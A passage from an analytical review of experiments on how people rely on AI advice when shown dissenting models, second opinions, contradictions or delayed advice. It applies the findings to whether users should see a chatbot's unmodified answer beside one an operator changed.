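The second opinions in those experiments came without reasons. A chatbot's unmodified answer would usually include an argument, which gives readers more to judge it by. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this with 178 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone saw the same model's predictions for 20 reviews. One group saw only those predictions, and a second also saw highlights on the words that supported each one. A third group saw those highlights and a second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words highlighted.

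People who saw the dissenting model followed the first model's wrong predictions less often than those who saw only the first model's reasons (p < 0.001). Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues argue that the dissent can't have just made people distrust all of the first model's predictions, because that would have lowered their accuracy.

Blanket distrust of the first model would have lowered accuracy too little for Reingold and colleagues' experiment to detect reliably. The two models disagreed on about 10% of the reviews available for testing, and the experiment drew all 20 of its reviews from that group. The first model was right on 12 of them and wrong on 8. If the second model's dissent made people 20 percentage points less likely to follow the first model on every review, they would on average get 1.6 more of the 8 right and 2.4 fewer of the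 12. That is a net loss of 0.8 reviews out of 20, or 4 percentage points, which a comparison between groups of about 45 people could easily miss. The result is therefore compatible with either better judgment or blanket distrust.

Choosing only reviews on which the models disagreed also removed the main benefit of a second answer, which is that people can use disagreement to decide which predictions to check. In normal use, the second model would disagree on about one review in ten, and people would usually be right to follow the first model, which was 87% accurate overall, on the rest.

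A fourth group saw evidence for and against each prediction, all from the first model. This group followed wrong predictions more often than those who saw the dissenting model (p = 0.009), so contrary evidence alone doesn't explain the effect. Such evidence seems to influence people more when a second model reaches the opposite conclusion. A full unmodified answer might therefore unsettle users more than a list of caveats below the delivered answer.

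The group that saw the dissent trusted the AI's suggestions the least. Many of its members wrote that they distrusted them, and a few said they chose whichever prediction had more highlighted words. Users could make a similar mistake with chatbot answers by choosing the longer one. If an operator has told its assistant to be brief, users might choose the unmodified answer only because it is longer.

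### Second opinions on request

Lu and colleagues ran a third experiment to see whether people would make better use of a second opinion if they had to ask for it. Some of the 336 participants had no access to second opinions, while the others could press a button to see one. Depending on the group, the second opinions usually agreed or usually disagreed with the AI.

Most people with the button never pressed it. Only 31 people pressed it at least once in the group with mostly agreeing opinions, and 44 in the group with mostly disagreeing ones. Counting those who never pressed it, people with the button still rejected the AI's right verdicts more often than those without it, and their over-reliance didn't reliably fall.

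The result was more promising for the 31 people who asked for mostly agreeing opinions. Lu and colleagues paired each of them with someone of similar age, education and background who had no button for requesting second opinions. The people who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their counterparts. The two groups' accuracy figures imply that both rejected about 20% of its right verdicts, so over-reliance was lower without a visible increase in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% with the second opinions and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people who asked for mostly disagreeing opinions, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

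Lu and colleagues suggest that people ask for another opinion when they suspect the AI is wrong. The evidence for this is weak. In the group with mostly agreeing opinions, participants who used the button pressed it on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. People who press an optional button may also be more careful than people who don't, in ways that matching by age and education can't account for.

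An operator could easily put the unmodified answer behind a link, but it couldn't ensure that the two answers usually agree, because that depends on the intervention. An intervention that made only light factual corrections would leave most conclusions unchanged, which resembles the favourable case. An instruction to recommend new laptops might reverse most answers about batteries, and asking for the unmodified answer would then be more like consulting someone who usually disagrees.

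### One dissenter and an even split

With more than two answers, users can also see how many are on each side. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 people make 50 predictions each. Depending on the group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend within two years, or would want a second date. Participants made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then decided. Each AI was right 70% of the time. In the income and dating tasks, participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one. For income, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs did not improve accuracy over three.

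In the groups with five advisers, the split varied from case to case. The table shows relative AI reliance, then relative self-reliance, with the majority counted as the advice, and their sum:

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.99 + 0.20 = 1.19 | 0.80 + 0.51 = 1.31 | 0.31 + 0.68 = 0.99 |
| Reoffending | 0.68 + 0.58 = 1.26 | 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 | 0.22 + 0.84 = 1.06 |
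| Dating | 0.63 + 0.44 = 1.07 | 0.43 + 0.62 = 1.05 | 0.24 + 0.67 = 0.91 |

A single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in the reoffending and dating tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this as relief from the pressure to conform, and some participants described such pressure. But one dissenter didn't consistently help people distinguish good advice from bad. The sum rose in the income task, fell in the reoffending task and hardly changed in the dating task. Some of these figures are based on few cases, because five advisers who agree are rarely wrong.

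When the advisers split three to two, consulting them didn't reliably improve accuracy in any of the tasks. Confidence fell in the reoffending task and in the income task, where it went from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that wide disagreement confuses people. One participant in a three-adviser group wrote, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me".

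A majority of three to two is weak evidence, so people who mostly kept their own answer and felt less sure of it may have been reacting sensibly rather than out of confusion. Participants also rated the AI support as about equally confusing whether it came from one, three or five advisers, although these ratings covered all 50 cases, not just the close splits.

The delivered and unmodified answers make a panel of two, which can only agree or split evenly, so the three-to-two split is a closer comparison for their disagreement than the lone dissenter. Becoming less confident when the two answers disagree is appropriate if the delivered answer is doubtful, but not if somebody had good reason to change the original. The panel's advisers were all small prediction programs trained on the same cases, so they probably shared some mistakes, as two versions of one model would.

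### Two passages from one chatbot

In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), participants knew that every passage they read came from the same chatbot. The 252 participants, from the US and UK, first said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three passages and answered questions about the topic. The accurate passages named the United Kingdom and the false ones named Germany, with similar supporting details.

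People thought less of the chatbot's abilities when its passages disagreed, by about 0.16 of a standard deviation. They also followed it less. Lee and colleagues counted how many people whose first answer differed from the chatbot's ended up adopting it. With a single passage, or several that agreed, almost everyone did. When three passages were split, fewer people adopted the majority's answer:

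| What people read | Moved from a wrong answer to the right one | Moved from the right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The disagreement made people rely less on the chatbot, but the drop was only slightly larger when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The numbers are small, and everyone answered the same question, so another topic could give a different result.

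Lee and colleagues didn't make this count for two passages that disagreed, because there was no majority to follow. This case is the most similar to showing users both a delivered and an unmodified answer. The only measure for these readers is a comprehension score, the share of three questions they answered correctly. Across the whole experiment, average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. After adjusting for other factors, including the share of passages that were accurate, Lee and colleagues found slightly better comprehension among people who read two disagreeing passages, but not among those who read three.

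They suggest that a manageable difficulty makes people read more carefully. Some comments support this. One participant said the differing answers "made me think more about what the text was saying". But scores also rose with the share of accurate passages, so scores probably reflected what people could learn from the passages as well as how carefully they read. Because two passages disagreed only when exactly one was accurate, it is hard to separate the benefit of noticing a conflict from the benefit of seeing the right answer.

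Another participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Some people chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. None of these is a reliable way to choose between a delivered and an unmodified answer. Strong steering can make text less coherent, so readers might prefer the unmodified answer for its style even when the steered one gives better advice.

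### Contradictions that readers can resolve

Disagreement should be more useful when the text contains enough information to settle it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' main experiment included a few such cases. Their 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

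Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could see from those figures that the share is about half.

People agreed with the AI's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the added persuasiveness of an explanation. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, and there were only three, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the drop.

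None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether people would also reject right answers with contradictory explanations. This gap matters when users see two versions of an answer. The delivered and unmodified answers may both recommend a new battery but give different release dates for the laptop. A user who treated every contradiction as a sign of error might reject good advice over a detail.

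The contradiction about Brazil was also easier to resolve than most differences between two answers. If one answer is to replace a laptop's battery and the other is to buy a new laptop, arithmetic usually won't show which is right. Facts that appear in both answers may help. For example, if both list a battery at $60, a new laptop at $600 and no other fault in the old one, the customer can see that the recommendation to buy a new laptop lacks a reason, and can ask for one.

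In Kim and colleagues' study, links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When there was no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Links gave people a way to check an answer, which a conflicting answer doesn't. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

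Checking often failed even when a source was one click away. In the earlier example, a reader who looked up all 40 disputed questions and always found the truth scored 95. If she instead kept correct delivered answers 81.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 37.0% of the time, the rates among people who opened links, she would score only 81. That is one more than if she had never seen the unmodified answers. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for everyday questions, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

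Users can resolve a disagreement between answers by asking more questions. In the earlier study with ChatGPT, one participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car had appeared before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, spent three more rounds asking about individual facts, and reached the right answer. The second date helped because it showed the participant which fact to ask about.

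### An answer that somebody chose to change

All these experiments presented the answers as alternatives of similar standing, and nobody had chosen to replace one film verdict or one passage about Nobel laureates with the other. With an unmodified answer, somebody has decided that the user shouldn't receive it as it was. That decision is also evidence, but its meaning depends on the motive, as with the shop's advice to buy a new laptop.

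The 100-question example can show how much the motive matters. The original figures describe a helpful intervention, with 80 right answers delivered and 60 right unmodified ones. For a harmful intervention, suppose that the two kinds of answer swap places, so that only 60 of the delivered answers are right and 80 of the unmodified ones. Half of all interventions are helpful and half are harmful, and the reader can't check anything. These are the best average scores she can expect without being able to judge the answers themselves:

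| What the reader sees | Helpful intervention | Harmful intervention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delivered answer | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| The delivered answer and the true reason for the change | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Both answers, without the reason | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Both answers and the true reason | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the third row, she picks at random when the answers differ. Always choosing the delivered answer, or always choosing the unmodified one, would give the same average.

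To improve his score, a customer needs both the unmodified answer and the reason for the change. Together, they let him follow the delivered answer when the change was meant to help him and the original when it wasn't. If he learns only that a manufacturer paid for the recommendation, he knows to doubt it but doesn't have the better answer. Seeing both answers without the reason gives him the better one on most of the disputed questions, but he can't tell which it is.

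This depends on the operator giving the true reason. A shop that takes a manufacturer's money could say it changed the advice for security, and the customer would then follow the worse answer with more confidence than before. A reason he can check, such as the date his laptop stopped receiving updates, would protect him better than a general assurance.

It also depends on people using the stated reason for the change. Lu and colleagues' participants reacted similarly to a second opinion whether they thought it came from a person or an AI, so some users may notice only that the answers differ. But users can infer little about which answer is better from "from another AI", and much more from "changed because a manufacturer pays us". An experiment could test whether people use this extra information by showing everyone the same two answers and varying only the stated reason.

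## When the second answer appears, and automation bias

Giving people the unmodified answer and the reason for the change can help only if they read both and think about them. Research on automation bias suggests that many won't. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Skitka and others (1999) on how people with this bias ignore information that contradicts the machine. An unmodified answer is often information of this kind.

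Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked the bias to complacency, in which people check a machine less as they come to trust it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) covered the opposite error, the "disuse" of automation, as well as its "misuse".

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

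Recent experiments show how strongly an AI's answer can influence people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person received six questions about visual details in films and could leave any unanswered. Some could also consult an AI, which was almost always wrong. For example, it said that a character drives a Fiat 500, when the vehicle is a Toyota Aygo.

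In the last two experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Leaving a question unanswered cost them nothing. The AI's advice appeared only on request in the first of these experiments and automatically in the second:

| Group | Left unanswered, no bonus | Left unanswered, bonus | Right, no bonus | Right, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
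| AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| No AI (second experiment) | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Across the experiments, participants without a bonus got 27.5% of the questions right with no AI and 9.2% with it. They answered more questions with the AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the only experiment that measured confidence, participants without a bonus averaged 29.6 out of 100 with no AI and 75.9 with it.

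The bonus made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and got more answers right. But people with the bonus who could request advice still got 76% of the questions wrong and 16% right, and lost an average of 36 cents. They would have lost nothing by leaving every question unanswered. People with the bonus but no AI lost an average of about 3 cents.

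Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to such chatbots had some reason to believe this one. The experiments therefore show how readily people accept a plausible answer, but not whether they would accept one from a source they had reason to doubt.

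A second answer might make people more willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's single, decisive reply removes the friction that conflicting search results can create. A user who saw one answer naming a Fiat and another naming a Toyota would have a reason to pause. Nobody in these experiments saw two answers, so this is still a guess. A test would need to let participants decline to answer, because they can't express that caution in a forced choice.

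Some users may never compare the two answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used them for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Those who let more errors through tended to skip careful reading of the task and to copy and paste whole sections. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted it. These are correlations, so the habits may not have caused people to miss the errors. Still, a link to the unmodified answer is unlikely to help someone who has already pasted the delivered one into an email.

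### Judging before the advice appears

An operator could delay the AI's answer so that people have to think first. Kokje and colleagues tested several versions of this idea with people in Germany, who decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI classified 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, with 80 people, the AI's verdict appeared alongside half of the pairs. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, and they did so for 26.5% of those pairs. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's mistakes but also missed more of its correct verdicts. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

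In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but sometimes had to ask if they wanted a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for the score on 12.0% of the pairs where the AI was right and 19.9% of those where it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But those who asked were less likely to follow the verdict, and they did worse when the AI was right. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the score when they were already sceptical of the advice. A link below a delivered answer may also attract sceptical users, because it too offers more information about advice they have already read.

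In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the verdict already on the screen. For other pairs they judged first, and the verdict appeared only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their minds. The table shows their final mistakes as a share of all pairs:

| Type of mistake | Verdict shown with the photographs | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and the person was wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
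| Both were wrong, and the person saw the verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Both were wrong, and no verdict appeared | None | 1.9% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total mistakes could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance, but also makes people use less of the AI's correct advice. The third experiment only partly supports this. Over all pairs, when people judged first, they missed fewer of the AI's right answers than when the verdict appeared immediately. They rejected 41% of the correct verdicts that contradicted their first judgment, but these were all pairs they had already got wrong on their own.

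They were also fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. They switched to the right verdict in 59% of the cases where their first judgment was wrong, and kept their own judgment in 84% of the cases where it was right. These two reliance ratios add up to 1.43. People who saw the verdict immediately made no first judgment, so the same figure can't be calculated for them.

When advice appears only after a disagreement, people who make the same mistake as the AI get no prompt to reconsider. About a quarter of the AI's wrong verdicts matched the person's first judgment, so those verdicts never appeared. A shop that showed the unmodified answer only to customers who disagreed with the delivered one would have the same problem, because a customer who already wanted a new laptop would never see the case for a battery. The rule suggested earlier would avoid this because it depends on whether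 the two answers differ, not on what the customer thinks.

### Doctors who kept their first diagnosis

Asking people to judge first can make them too attached to their own answer. In Cabitza and colleagues' six simulations, medical professionals recorded a diagnosis from a scan, a heart trace or an endoscopy video before seeing an AI's advice. In most of the simulations, the AI was right about 80% of the time. When it contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis in 28% of cases, with rates ranging from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays.

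The pooled results imply that professionals accepted correct advice only about a third of the time when their first diagnosis was wrong, and resisted wrong advice more than four-fifths of the time when their first diagnosis was right. Cabitza and colleagues call the failure to accept correct advice self-anchoring bias, and they found little automation bias. Seeing the advice still raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

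They also report that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of cases, but this figure makes the professionals look worse than they were. A case in which the professional and the AI were both right counts as appropriate only if the professional became more confident, so someone who was already certain of a correct diagnosis lowers the score.

Everyone in these simulations made a judgement before seeing the advice, so the results can't show whether the order caused the under-use. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders by giving 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first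 scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for doctors without it, so doctors usually benefited from being influenced by it.

Asking users to judge first also caused a technical problem in the trial. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the chat before the AI analysed the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Telling the AI to ignore the doctor's answers didn't always work. An operator who asks for the user's opinion would therefore need to keep it out of the input for both the delivered and the unmodified answer. Otherwise both answers might lean towards the user's opinion, and the user would take their agreement as confirmation.

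Doctors' resistance to AI advice may not extend to the general public. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained bad advice convincingly. An unmodified answer could therefore help doctors most by drawing their attention to good advice, and laypeople most by making them doubt bad advice.

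### An argument for the other answer when trust is high

A system could also adjust what it shows based on how much each user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with science questions that had two possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and chose again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next prediction came with an argument supporting it, and if the rating was above 8, the next prediction came with an argument for the other answer.

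One of the experiments used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. The table covers only the questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| Outcome | No added arguments | Arguments matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Rejected right advice, when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answer was right, when trust was above 8 or below 5 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

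Srinivasan and Thomason's results show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. For everyone with very high or very low trust, the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the sum of the two reliance ratios rose from 1.17 to 1.32. This suggests that people with high trust didn't follow wrong advice less often simply because they had become warier of all advice. The groups were small and some people supplied many more of the cases than others, but similar experiments with a simulated AI, including one with doctors, had similar results.

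The opposing arguments in this experiment were similar to unmodified answers. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. For people with high trust, the system also showed the reasoning from a run that reached the other answer, if there was one. The two answers came from the same model and differed by chance, and seeing the second one helped these people. An unmodified answer could help in the same way when it disagrees with the delivered one, but when it agrees, it might reassure people who already trust the system too much.

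In the experiments with a simulated AI, showing opposing arguments on every question helped less than showing them only when trust was high. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw opposing arguments than if they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine such arguments less closely when they see them all the time. Users might also read an unmodified answer less closely if it appeared below every reply.

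Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance, although it gave them no new information. Part of the benefit of a second answer may therefore come from the time it takes to read. To separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the delay, an experiment on unmodified answers would need a group that waits just as long without seeing one.

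This method would be hard to use in a real chatbot. Participants learned whether the AI was right after every question and then stated their trust in it, but chatbot users normally do neither. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier interactions, their best estimates correlated with the stated ratings at only about 0.5. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the user. Finally, a dishonest shop that could detect a doubtful customer might show him only arguments for the laptop, and Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using their method to manipulate people.

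### Four ways to show the unmodified answer

Nobody seems to have tested the timing of an unmodified answer, so this table is based on inference from the nearest experiments:

| Design | Mistake it should reduce | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified answer first | Following a delivered answer that the intervention made worse | Rejecting a delivered answer that the intervention improved |
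| Delivered answer first | Rejecting an improved answer | Following a worsened answer |
| Both together | Following a worsened answer | Rejecting an improved answer, or choosing whichever fits an existing belief |
| Unmodified answer on request | Rejecting an improved answer out of general distrust | Following a worsened answer without opening the link |

**Unmodified answer first.** The best evidence on order comes from a study of online shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the US to imagine buying products for a friend. Participants saw customer reviews and an AI summary, in either order, and each could be positive or negative. Whichever they saw first anchored their opinion. Reviews seen second could still shift that opinion, but a summary seen second could not. People also underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

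The experiment tested order directly, but it compared an AI's text with real customers' words. An unmodified answer comes from the same AI as the delivered one, so whichever appears second may change opinions as little as the summary did. If so, showing the unmodified answer first would protect the laptop owner from a sponsor's instruction, but it would hurt him if an engineer had corrected the advice for good reason. He would also have to read a draft the operator thinks is worse before getting the answer he asked for.

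**Showing the delivered answer first** suits a factual corrector, because users would see the right price before the wrong one. It would also suit a shop with a sponsor, which could claim to be transparent while its preferred answer made the first impression. The second answer may matter less the later it appears. In the sponsored-book experiment described earlier, few people gave up their choice when they later learned which books were sponsored.

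A late second opinion can still be useful if people have time for it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote better essays when they got access to a language model late than when they had it from the start. They could use it to check their work and add viewpoints they had missed. Under time pressure, late access hardly helped. The people with late access had formed their own views before they saw any AI text, whereas a chatbot user would go from one AI answer to another. If an operator shows the delivered answer first, the unmodified one should at least appear before the user buys anything.

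Showing both answers at once should weaken the advantage of coming first, although on a phone one will still appear above the other. The main risk is that users pick the answer they already agree with. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with help from AIs. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, but when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, they missed 64.5%. A customer who already wants a new laptop could find similar support in whichever answer recommends one. The used-car displays that Mishra and colleagues tested were also simultaneous, and they didn't help people recognise the AI's mistakes.

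**On request.** How often people ask for AI advice depends heavily on the task. They asked on about 88% of the film questions when no bonus was at stake, but on only 26.5% of the face pairs. They may have felt able to compare two faces themselves but not to answer the film questions. Users who see a link to an unmodified answer already have an answer, so many may see no need to open it. Most people in the film-review experiment never asked for a second opinion, and the interviewees who tried DISARM's prototype rarely used its panel.

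The people who open the link will probably be those who already doubt the delivered answer. The unmodified answer may confirm their doubts if the delivered answer is wrong, but it may also give them a reason to reject a correct one. Users who trust the delivered answer too much are the least likely to look, though in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments they were the ones who benefited from an opposing argument. To reach them without measuring anyone's trust, an operator could open the unmodified answer automatically when it leads to a different conclusion and a mistake would be serious, and otherwise leave it behind a link. This combination is also untested.
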